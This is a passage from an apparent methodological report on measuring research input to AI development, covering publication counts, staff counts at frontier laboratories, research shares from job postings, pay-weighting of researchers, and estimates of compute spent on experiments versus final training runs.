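Even a perfect database records only what people publish and whom they credit. Author lists can lengthen because projects need more people, which is a real increase in effort, or because teams start to list colleagues they would once have thanked in a footnote. In both cases, the number of authors grows faster than the number of papers. In the earlier example, longer lists account for 0.22 of the 0.63 growth in authors. Dividing each paper's credit among its authors removes the effect of changes in crediting, but also any real growth in team size, because the shares add up to the number of papers.

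AI assistance can have the opposite effect, making the paper count grow faster than the author count. Suppose the same researchers go from one paper each in 2025 to 1.3 in 2026, only because language models help them write faster. The paper count grows by 0.26 log units with no additional research, while the author count stays flat. The problem is visible as a rise in papers per author.

But AI models may also have proposed ideas or run experiments for those papers. Part of the extra output would then reflect real research input from AI, which an author count leaves out entirely. A paper count for these years is likely to overstate the growth in human effort.

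Secrecy is harder to detect. Besiroglu and colleagues observed in 2022 that even companies known for guarding their technology were fairly open about AI research. That was a reasonable assumption for models published up to 2021, but it is risky for today's frontier laboratories. Suppose a laboratory grows from 200 researchers who publish 100 papers a year to 800 who publish 80. A paper count would show its research input falling, even though its staff had quadrupled. If the secretive laboratories are also growing fastest, measured input across the whole field will grow more slowly than actual input, and the estimate of r will be too high.

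When a company becomes more secretive, it publishes fewer papers per employee, but missing data can produce the same pattern. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, studied more than 13 million articles from 2018 to 2025 and found that fewer of them listed their authors' institutions. He thinks the main reason is probably that publishers supplied less of this information, with some technical faults during OpenAlex's move to Walden. A search by company will therefore miss some of its papers. Searching for the names of known employees avoids this problem.

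Author counts from the database miss engineers who never publish. This doesn't bias the measured growth rate as long as those engineers remain a constant share of the workforce. But if laboratories hire them faster than they hire authors, the author count will grow more slowly than the workforce, while the number of papers, authors per paper and papers per author can all look normal. Only evidence from outside the publication record, such as staff numbers or the contributor lists in some model reports, would reveal the gap.

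## Estimating research staff at frontier laboratories

Staff counts include engineers and researchers who never publish, even at the most secretive companies. But they usually cover all employees, so estimating research staff requires knowing how fast the total has grown and how the researchers' share has changed.

### Where staff counts come from

A securities filing is the best source because it gives a count for the whole company on a stated date. Anthropic had to file one before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a warning that the information is incomplete and may change,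 but a past headcount is unlikely to change much.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2016 tax form reported 52 individuals employed during that calendar year. Epoch AI's company database, described in *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), records this figure as the staff count for December 31, 2016. But the form's figure would also include anyone who left earlier in the year, so the number at the end of December may have been lower.

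Journalists supply some of the missing staff counts. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. The Epoch AI database collects such reports alongside company statements. In September 2025 it held 40 staff counts for seven companies, each with a source and a confidence rating. Epoch AI uses public reports so that anyone can check them. PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies, also sells staff counts, but its subscribers may not be able to trace a count to its source or tell whether it includes contractors.

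LinkedIn counts a company's staff by how many people list it as their employer in their profiles. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, collected these totals for many AI companies in August 2025. The totals can be inaccurate because people who have left may still list the company, and contractors may list it as their employer. LinkedIn also rounds large totals.

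Some companies name the contributors to a model in its technical report. These lists leave out most sales and office staff, and the best ones separate people by role. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3, for example, has separate lists for research and engineering staff, data annotators, and business and compliance staff. But each report covers a single model, and the company decides whom to credit. If it credits people more generously in its next report, the list will grow faster than the research team.

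| Company | Date | Staff | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Tax form | You and colleagues |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | 6,500 | LinkedIn profiles | Schons and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report | Pasricha |
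| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Securities filing | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | 2,000 | LinkedIn profiles | Schons and colleagues |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Securities filing | EconoTimes |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025 | 6,500 | LinkedIn profiles | Schons and colleagues |
| Megvii (China) | August 2025 | 428 | LinkedIn profiles | Schons and colleagues |

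Data on Chinese companies are especially weak. Epoch AI left Alibaba out of its database because too little information was available. Megvii is an image-recognition company, not a leading developer of language models. Its LinkedIn count may also be far too low, as Schons and colleagues warn that the site covers some regions poorly.

Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in the 21 months between the two counts in its filing, a log growth of 1.73, or 0.99 a year. At that constant rate, Anthropic would have had about 1,700 employees in early August 2025, so LinkedIn's 2,000 looks reasonable. For OpenAI, growth of 0.85 a year from 770 employees in late 2023 gives roughly 3,300 by August 2025, about half the LinkedIn total. Either OpenAI grew much faster than that, or many of the profiles belong to people who weren't on its staff. Measuring growth from the press count to the LinkedIn count would give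 about 1.25 a year, with no way to tell how much of it came from hiring, so it is safer to use the same kind of source for both counts.

### The growth rates in use

Tadepalli bases the input growth of 0.86 a year on two published figures. Ho and Whitfill put the growth rate of OpenAI's staff at 0.85. Davidson and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's data to estimate that headcount at AI laboratories had grown by roughly 140% a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That is a 2.4-fold increase each year, or a log rate of 0.88.

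The two figures are close, but they aren't independent, because Epoch AI's data include OpenAI. The growth rate also depends heavily on the period chosen. OpenAI grew from 52 people at the end of 2016 to 375 in February 2023, a rate of only about 0.32 a year. An efficiency estimate based on models from those years shouldn't be paired with a growth rate from the hiring boom that followed.

A growth rate for several laboratories also depends on how the analyst combines them. Suppose one laboratory grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 and another from 6,000 to 7,200. The average of their log growth rates is 0.64, but their combined staff grows from 7,000 to 10,200, a log growth rate of 0.38. The combined figure is better for comparison with the efficiency of the whole field because it weights each employee equally, whereas an average of company rates gives a small startup as much weight as Google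 DeepMind.

### Divisions, mergers and contractors

Google and Meta employ many people who do not work on AI research. LinkedIn's total for Meta was 70,000, and growth in that total would be a poor measure of growth in the company's AI teams. For companies like these, Epoch AI counts the staff of the main AI division where one exists, such as Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's headcount still isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because it covers one division rather than a whole company. Many OpenAI employees work in support roles, while people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may belong to other parts of Google. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, note that Google's existing sales organization distributes Gemini, its main AI model. Google DeepMind's headcount is therefore probably closer to a count of research staff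 than OpenAI's, although it excludes AI researchers elsewhere in Google.

Mergers can inflate measured staff growth. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. If DeepMind had 1,500 people at the time and Brain had 1,000, a series that follows DeepMind would jump from 1,500 to 2,500, a log increase of 0.51, without any hiring. Adding Brain's staff to the earlier years removes the jump. Meta's series needs a similar correction because the company reorganized its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

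Companies also differ in what they outsource, so the same work can add to one laboratory's headcount but not another's. Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, which leave out part-time data contractors. In early 2026 xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data work, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no openings specifically for data labelers, according to Denain and Hutcheson. These differences don't affect growth rates unless a company changes what it outsources. If a laboratory with 1,000 employees moved 300 contract labelers onto its payroll, its log headcount would rise by 0.26 with no additional work.

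### Old counts with new dates

Epoch AI warns that a staff count in a press report may already be months old when it is published. The company database therefore stores both the publication date and the date each count applies to, but the second is only as reliable as the information in the original report.

For a company growing at 0.85 a year, a count that is six months old is 35% too low. The estimated growth rate will still be right if every count is equally old, but not if the delay changes. Suppose two counts appear two years apart, the first current and the second six months old. They cover only a year and a half of growth, so dividing that growth by two years gives 0.64 instead of 0.85.

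Readers can also mistake extrapolated counts for new data. For a chart of revenue per employee, Epoch AI needed staff counts as recent as its revenue figures, so it assumed that headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic had kept growing at their average rate over the previous six months. That was a sensible way to fill the gap, but fitting a growth rate to the extrapolated values would return the rate Epoch AI had assumed.

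### From total staff to research staff

The number of research staff is the total multiplied by the research share, so

growth of research staff = growth of total staff + growth of the research share

Suppose a company's total staff grow at 0.85 log units a year while the research share falls from 50% to 30% over two years. The share changes by ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 over the two years, which lowers the growth rate of research staff by about a quarter of a log unit, to about 0.60 a year. If the company starts with 1,000 employees, it ends with about 5,470, while its research staff grow from 500 to about 1,640. Total staff multiply by about 2.3 each year and research staff by about 1.8.

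The result is sensitive to how far the share fell. If it fell only to 40%, research staff would grow at 0.74 a year, and if it fell to 20%, they would grow at 0.39. Tadepalli uses the growth of total headcount as the growth of research input, which assumes that the share did not change.

An analyst estimating growth in research staff doesn't have to settle exactly who is a researcher. A narrow definition and a broad one can give the same growth rate, provided the analyst applies one of them consistently and the two groups grow at the same pace. A fall in the research share of staff from 20% to 12% has the same effect on estimated growth as a fall from 50% to 30%, because both are declines of 40%.

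The seniority of research staff can change too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior roles had become a smaller share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. A headcount gives a recent graduate the same weight as someone with ten years' experience, so it may understate the growth in research labor when new hires are more senior.

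### What job postings reveal about the mix

Companies rarely publish the share of their staff who do research, but they do advertise jobs. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the openings at several leading laboratories by type of work. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work ("go-to-market") had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

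Job titles can hide this shift. At each company, six percentage points of the rise came from jobs helping customers adopt AI. Many of these jobs have technical titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer", so a count of engineers by title would include them. Other engineers work on products that have little to do with training language models more efficiently. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, seven for robotics and 21 for its own chips. The chip jobs made up 3% of all its openings, which implies about 700 openings in total, only about 50 of them in research.

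Job openings are an unreliable measure of staff numbers, however, because one listing may lead to ten hires or none. A team with 20 openings may be large already or may not exist yet. Listings for hard-to-fill jobs may also stay up longer, and a company can recruit well-known researchers without advertising.

Even if job openings matched hires exactly, they would describe only the people joining. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 40% of them researchers. It then hires 3,000 more, 12% of them researchers, and nobody leaves. The number of researchers rises from 800 to 1,160, but their share of all staff falls to 23%, still almost twice their share of the new hires. In logs, total staff grow by 0.92 and research staff by 0.37.

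Job postings are therefore better evidence of whether the research share of staff is rising or falling than of how much it is changing. If people leave research and other jobs at similar rates, the share falls whenever researchers make up a smaller fraction of new hires than of existing staff. Research made up 12% of openings at one company and 7% at the other, so its share of staff was probably falling at both, unless each research listing led to many more hires than each sales listing.

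The rise in go-to-market hiring gives a rough idea of how fast research's share is falling. If research had kept a constant share of the other openings, its share of all openings would have fallen by about 17% at Anthropic and 12% at OpenAI over the year. Applying the 0.85 figure to OpenAI's research staff in 2025 and 2026 therefore probably overstates their growth.

### Classifying LinkedIn profiles

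A more direct method is to read employees' profiles and decide which employees are researchers. Schons and colleagues did this mainly for 403 consultancies with about 3.3 million employees, hoping to find people who could work on AI safety. They also tried it on AI laboratories and on companies with no AI research.

They looked for people with strong technical skills, such as the ability to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch or to turn a description of a method into working code. Two reviewers judged 585 profiles by this definition and identified 153 experts. The study then used two kinds of automatic estimator:

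- Keyword filters began with profiles that mentioned machine learning or a related term. Some then required words typical of experts, such as "research scientist" or "interpretability". Others excluded profiles with words such as "customer" or "management".
- Three language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, read about 250,000 profiles and accepted or rejected each person.

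On the 585 profiles, one keyword filter correctly rejected 98% of the non-experts but found only 30% of the experts. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost as many non-experts and found 59% of the experts. A statistical model combined three filters with the three language models and accounted for the mistakes they often shared. It found 79% of the experts and rejected 93% of the non-experts. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the keywords using 421 of the same profiles.

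Errors of this size would only slightly distort the estimated growth rate at a laboratory with many researchers. In the earlier example, where the research share falls from 50% to 30%, a classifier with the combined model's error rates would accept 43% of the staff at the start and 29% at the end. Research staff would appear to grow at 0.65 a year instead of 0.60. At a consultancy where only 1% of employees are experts, the same classifier would accept about 8%, most of them false matches.

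To correct for false matches, Schons and colleagues started by assuming that experts make up an average of 10% of staff at companies with fewer than 100 employees, 1% at those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1% at larger ones. These figures are far too low for a frontier laboratory, though they may suit consultancies.

| Organization | LinkedIn profiles | Accepted by Claude, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | Estimated experts | 80% interval |
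|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285; 1,330; 1,803 | 237 | 166–414 |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397; 454; 845 | 96 | 61–173 |
| Mistral AI | 440 | 61; 73; 100 | 27 | 12–57 |
| Meta | 70,000 | No results | 27 | 3–105 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | No results | 9 | 1–26 |
| Mila | 872 | No results | 0 | 0–0 |

Schons and colleagues call the figure of nine for Anthropic implausibly low. They had no language-model results for the company, so they used keyword counts to generate artificial employee records. Their broad filter had matched 276 Anthropic profiles. They regard the OpenAI result of 96 people as a success because the method found many experts there compared with most companies. But 96 would be only 1.5% of OpenAI's profiles, and even the strictest of the three language models accepted four times as many.

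The method also found no experts at the clothing company Patagonia or the British Museum. This result supports the method less than it seems to, because the study assumed from the start that experts were extremely rare in such organizations.

The intervals are wide as well. The top of OpenAI's interval is 2.8 times the bottom, and the top of Anthropic's is 26 times the bottom. The estimate for all 403 consultancies together is 1,121 experts, with an interval from 252 to 3,165. These ranges still leave out some of the uncertainty. For example, the interval for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, runs from zero to zero. The calculation allows for some variation in the assumed share of experts, but not for an assumption that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

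If staff estimates for two dates two years apart had independent errors as large as those in OpenAI's interval, the growth rate would be uncertain by about 0.37 a year in either direction, which is too much to distinguish 0.60 from 0.85. But if an analyst used the same classifier and definition at both dates, many of the errors would be the same and cancel.

A version designed for laboratories could do much better. Schons and colleagues suggest starting from assumptions that suit such organizations, or having language models read every profile. An analyst could also use the dates in people's job histories to reconstruct each laboratory's staff in earlier years. Multiplying the research share at each date by the total staff reported in filings for that date would give a time series of research staff. The main obstacle may be that some profiles contain little detail. Many people at OpenAI and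 Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", which could describe someone who designs training methods or maintains the payment system.

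## Weighting researchers by pay

A company that doubles its research staff in a year is unlikely to keep the same mix of junior and senior people. It may hire mostly juniors because experienced people are scarce, or it may favor experienced people. A headcount doesn't measure this change in the mix.

Analysts usually adjust for differences in researchers' output by weighting each researcher by pay. An employer who pays one researcher three times as much as another presumably expects about three times as much output from the higher-paid one, so an analyst can count that researcher as three of the other.

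### Turning pay into a measure of research labor

The best-known method divides research spending by a wage. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used it for computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole, and called the result the effective number of researchers. If the wage is $100,000, a company that spends $10 million a year on researchers has 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 people at $100,000 each or 20 people at $500,000 each. If later hires are less talented and earn less, each one adds less to the total.

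"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of chip researchers by adding up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, a log growth rate of about 0.07 a year.

The division by a wage comes from a growth model in which new ideas depend on research spending, M, so that dA/dt = α · M. Dividing both sides by A and bringing in the wage, w, gives

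(1/A) · dA/dt = (α · w/A) · (M/w)

Here A is the productivity of the whole economy, and in the model wages rise in step with it. The first bracket therefore stays constant, and the second is the number of people the money could hire. Without the division, research input would seem to grow whenever the country got richer, even if the same people kept doing the same research. This argument doesn't carry over neatly to AI software, where efficiency may triple in a year and wages don't, but dividing by a wage still converts an amount of money into a number of people.

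The other method is a headcount at fixed pay. The analyst counts the researchers in each grade every year and multiplies each count by that grade's pay in a chosen base year. Statisticians measure the growth of an economy's output the same way, by valuing each year's goods at constant prices. This method needs more detailed data than total spending, but it doesn't count a pay rise as extra research.

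### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 senior researchers at $1 million each and 400 juniors at $300,000 each. A year later it employs 120 seniors and 800 juniors. Senior pay has doubled to $2 million, junior pay hasn't changed, and the average wage in the economy has risen from $100,000 to $104,000.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Log growth | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
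| Headcount | 500 | 920 | 0.61 | How many more people do research? |
| Headcount at first-year pay | $220 million | $360 million | 0.49 | How much more research labor is there, if a senior's worth relative to a junior hasn't changed? |
| Payroll | $220 million | $480 million | 0.78 | How much more does the laboratory spend on researchers? |
| Payroll divided by the economy-wide wage | 2,200 | 4,615 | 0.74 | How many more average workers could the same money hire? |

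The count at fixed pay grows more slowly than headcount because most of the new people are juniors. If the laboratory had ended the year with 250 seniors and 670 juniors, headcount would still have grown by 0.61, but the count at fixed pay would have grown by 0.72.

Both spending figures, 0.74 and 0.78, are too high to be measures of research labor under any fixed weights. If a senior always counts as the same number of juniors, total growth must fall between the growth of the seniors, 0.18, and that of the juniors, 0.69. The payroll figure is right as a measure of research labor only if each senior contributed twice as much in the second year as in the first.

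The choice of base year matters less. A senior counts as 3.3 juniors at first-year pay and 6.7 at second-year pay, and switching from the first to the second lowers the growth rate from 0.49 to 0.41. If a senior is worth only two juniors, the growth rate is 0.55. For a long series, an analyst can reset the weights every few years and link the growth rates, preferably avoiding years when companies were sharply bidding up pay for one grade.

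### Choosing the wage to divide by

The result of the effective-researchers method depends on which wage the payroll is divided by. Dividing the laboratory's payroll by its own average pay, which rises from $440,000 to about $522,000, gives 500 and then 920. These figures equal the headcount, so they don't weight researchers by pay.

A better wage series tracks pay within each grade over time. The second-year staff cost $480 million but would have cost $360 million at first-year pay, so pay for the same work rose by 0.29 log units. Subtracting 0.29 from payroll growth of 0.78 gives 0.49, which is the growth of the count at fixed pay. The two methods agree when the wage series follows each grade's pay. An economy-wide wage gives a similar answer only if researchers' pay moves with pay in the rest of the economy. That assumption may be adequate for several decades of chip research, but it is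 a poor one for AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026.

Bloom and colleagues point out that even the college-graduate wage has a flaw. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, which would hold down average graduate income. The wage of a graduate of constant ability would then have risen faster than the wage series they used, and the true number of effective researchers would have grown more slowly than they estimated. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the graduate wage.

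The talent problem may be large over long periods. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings data to estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. They attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education, which also lowers the average ability of graduates in general. If researchers and other graduates both become less able, spending per researcher and the wage fall together, so the standard method of dividing spending by the wage tracks only the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work when they warn that dividing by wages only partly corrects spending.

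A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 0.012 a year. That is more than a quarter of the growth rate of 0.043 a year that Bloom and colleagues found for US research effort since the 1930s, but far less than staff growth of 0.85 a year at an AI laboratory. A laboratory growing that fast might run out of the best candidates much sooner. We can't tell how soon from the US estimate, because it mostly reflects changes in who goes to college.

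Pay weights also change what λ means in the law of motion. If R is a plain headcount and later hires are weaker, each added person contributes less, so the fitted λ is lower. Weighting by pay already reduces how much those hires add to R, which Bloom and colleagues give as a reason for setting λ to 1 in their main results. Using pay weights with a low λ taken from a headcount study therefore adjusts for talent twice.

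Bloom and colleagues divide all research spending, including equipment, by the wage. For AI, that would count spending on chips as if it were spending on researchers, although the price of computation has fallen sharply relative to wages. If a laboratory keeps its spending on computation constant while the price falls by 30%, it gets 43% more computation. If wages rise by 4% over the same period, dividing that spending by the wage would show a slight decline. It is safer to divide only staff spending by the wage and to measure computation separately.

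### Where the pay data come from

Few public records show what AI researchers earn, so Whitfill and Wu had to combine many sources to build a wage series for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's accounts, 2014–2023 | Total spending on staff | Covers everyone, not only researchers |
| OpenAI's accounts as a nonprofit, 2016–2018 | Total spending on staff | Ends before the hiring boom |
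| H1B Grader, a site that republishes US visa records | Salaries offered to foreign workers | Leaves out stock |
| levels.fyi | Pay by company and grade, as employees report it | Depends on who chooses to report |
| Glassdoor | Pay by job title, as employees report it | Depends on who chooses to report |
| BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment site | Salaries in job advertisements | Shows offers, not what people earn |

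They had accounts for 13 of the 25 company-years in their date ranges, and for those they divided staff spending by headcount to get an average wage. For the rest, they looked for the salary of a "level III" research scientist in the other sources, news reports and the companies' job postings. They adjusted everything for inflation to 2023 dollars. They call the figures from accounts reliable and say the others involve a lot of estimation.

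The first half of the series uses average pay across all staff, and the second uses the salary of one grade. Average pay falls when a company hires more juniors, even if nobody takes a pay cut. The salary of one grade avoids this problem, so it is in principle the better wage to divide by, although the data for it are less reliable. Joining the two halves can distort wage growth. OpenAI's accounts stop after 2018, and from 2019 its series follows a research scientist instead of the average employee. If a scientist earns 1.5 times the average, the switch adds 0.41 to measured wage growth in that year, even if nobody gets a raise.

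Whitfill and Wu used salary data, which leave out stock, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total compensation. A salary of $300,000 therefore implies compensation of $750,000. They note that the exact percentage doesn't matter if it stays constant. But if the true share fell from 40% to 20% while salary stayed at $300,000, compensation would double to $1.5 million and their series would show no change.

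The paper uses wages to compare the price of labor with the price of compute. It measures labor by headcount, without weighting researchers by pay, and lists the lack of any quality adjustment as a limitation. Its data could support a count weighted at fixed pay only if someone added the number of people in each grade.

### Stock in Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic's filing gives a more recent figure. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month. This matches a calculation using the 5,300 people employed on the last day of the quarter, but the company was growing fast, so its average headcount over the quarter was lower. If staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.99 a year, the average was about 4,700 and the monthly cost per employee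 was closer to $121,000.

Even the lower figure comes to almost $1.3 million a year per employee, including sales and office staff. Under the 40% assumption, the average salary would be above $500,000, which looks too high for the whole company. If the average were $300,000, salary would be only 23% of compensation. The assumption may have been reasonable for 2014 to 2024, the years that Whitfill and Wu studied, but extending it to 2026 would be risky.

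The stock awards employees already hold are worth far more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which become shares if employees stay long enough. At the offer price of $83, these are worth about $43.9 million per employee, before subtracting what employees must pay to use their options.

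None of the value of these holdings should go into a measure of one year's research labor. The holdings equal about 34 years of compensation at the third-quarter rate, mainly because the company's value rose after it granted them. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires will each be worth $100 million or more. They may be excellent researchers, but their wealth also reflects having joined when the shares were cheap. Employees other than the founders could sell only 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, so most of the value wasn't available as cash that day.

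A company's reported expense for stock awards is more useful than the market value of the shares employees receive. Under US accounting rules, companies generally value an award when they grant it and spread the cost over the period in which the employee earns it. If someone receives $2 million of stock to earn over four years and the price then rises tenfold, the expense stays at $0.5 million a year, though the employee collects $5 million a year. The expense can still jump for reasons unrelated to research, because private companies often grant stock that employees can't receive until the company goes public, and then record several years of cost at once. An analyst should check for this before calculating growth over a period that includes a stock-market listing.

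### When companies bid for the same people

Pay weights work only if pay tracks contribution, and the competition for AI researchers gives reasons to doubt that it does. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies recruiting from the same small pool of people. When bidders are rich and the pool can't grow quickly, pay can rise far above what is needed to keep people in their jobs. Economists call the excess a scarcity rent, and it buys no extra research. According to Axios, some researchers expect their premium to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. If they are right, a payroll series will show research labor falling even though the same people are working as before.

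Laboratories also spend part of their payroll on retaining researchers. If a laboratory keeps the same 500 researchers but raises its payroll by 30% to stop competitors from hiring them, payroll grows by 0.26 log units while research labor doesn't grow at all. A large pay package also doesn't guarantee much work. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Counting the whole package in the year of hiring would make this person equal to 10,000 effective researchers at a wage of $100,000.

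A company may also pay for what a recruit knows. Apple is suing OpenAI over what it describes as an effort to extract confidential information from prospective hires, Axios reports. Whether or not Apple is right, a researcher who has seen a competitor's training methods is worth more to a new employer than an equally skilled one who hasn't. The new employer gains efficiency from research that someone else has already done, so adding the payment for that knowledge to the field's research input would count the same work twice.

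Pay can be a poor guide to differences between people even without a bidding war. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes a policy of equal pay among the founders, which can't show who contributed most. Researchers also care about the company's aims, access to computing power and freedom to choose their approach, and accepting less money for these reasons doesn't make someone a weaker researcher. It is therefore safer to compare pay between grades within one company than between companies.

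A defender of pay weights can reply that these companies choose to pay this much. They know their researchers better than outsiders do, and a company that offers someone $10 million a year must expect that person to add at least that much value. This expectation can be reasonable, because a better training method can save a laboratory a great deal of money on computation. On this view, the rise in senior pay is evidence that senior researchers have become more valuable, and leaving it out discards the best information available.

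This is a good argument for using pay to compare researchers at one time, but a weaker one for using it to compare them over time. The dollar value of a researcher's work is the improvement in efficiency multiplied by what each unit of improvement is worth. Suppose a researcher cuts the cost of training by 1% each year. If the laboratory's annual training bill rises from $100 million to $1 billion, the saving rises from $1 million to $10 million, even though the researcher's contribution is still 1%. Bigger compute budgets can also make a researcher more productive by allowing more experiments. But the index of research input counts that compute separately, so raising the researcher's weight as well would count it twice.

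The share of the value they add that researchers receive as pay can also change. Bloom and colleagues allow for employers paying workers less than the value they add, which doesn't distort the measure if the shortfall is a constant proportion. But if competition raises researchers' share from 20% to 40%, their pay doubles with no change in their work. Each of these problems affects pay growth more than it affects the ratio of senior to junior pay in a stable year, so the count at fixed pay is the least affected.

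### Measuring talent directly

Weighting researchers by citations instead would avoid the pay problem, since citations at least reflect what other researchers found useful. But scores built from publication records, such as the one by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, work poorly for laboratories that publish little. A scientist who joined a secretive laboratory in 2023 would keep collecting citations for earlier papers and get none for current work. Citations also take years to build up.

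Seniority is easier to observe, from job titles or the dates in a person's career history, but a longer career doesn't necessarily mean better research. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles over three decades, found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer, so they make up more of the older group. Biomedicine may differ from machine learning, and the quality of papers doesn't capture skills such as running a large project. Still, the finding is a reason not to raise people's weights for seniority alone. If a senior counts as two juniors, a team of 100 juniors who all become seniors will appear to double its research labor without anyone joining.

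Evidence from people who change jobs better captures the difference between the average researcher and the marginal one, meaning the latest hired. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people near the boundary between research and other work are the most likely to cross it. In a US survey that followed graduates over time, people who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. They also cite Danish data in which an expansion of PhD places coincided with a substantial drop in students' average IQ. Both results support giving later recruits less weight, but neither shows how much less for an AI laboratory, which can hire worldwide and may attract better candidates as it becomes better known.

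## Measuring compute spent on experiments

AI companies often spend more on research computing than on their staff. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development (R&D) compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Its figures for Z.ai, another Chinese developer of language models, are $183 million and $72 million for the first half of that year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers.

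These totals include final training runs, which don't belong in research input. Companies rarely publish the cost of those runs, so analysts estimate it and subtract it from the total.

### The subtraction method

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in this way, using a four-step method.

1. Find the company's R&D compute spending. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's comes from press reports.
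2. Estimate the cost of the final training run behind each released model. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, the base model's training counts only once.
3. Align the dates. Companies pay for a model's compute months before they release it, so Denain and Wu match each spending period with the models released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 goes with its releases from January to December 2025.
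4. Subtract the cost of the final runs from R&D compute spending.

The third step can matter a lot. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in early 2025, so matching 2024 spending with 2024 releases would have left out the company's most expensive run of the period.

For most models, the second step starts from an estimate of training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). The conversion to dollars is

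cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the chip, or GPU, could perform if it were never idle. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. They assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and $1.50–$3.00 per GPU-hour.

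A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilization takes about 3.4 million GPU-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. The cost ranges from $3.6 million with the most favorable values in both ranges to $17 million with the least favorable. To reflect this uncertainty in their results, Denain and Wu repeat the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the second range is about a third of the middle of the first, so using the second range roughly triples the estimated cost of this stage.

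For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the estimated cost of all OpenAI's final runs in the period.

### Results for individual companies

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Remainder |
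|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $0.48 billion | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
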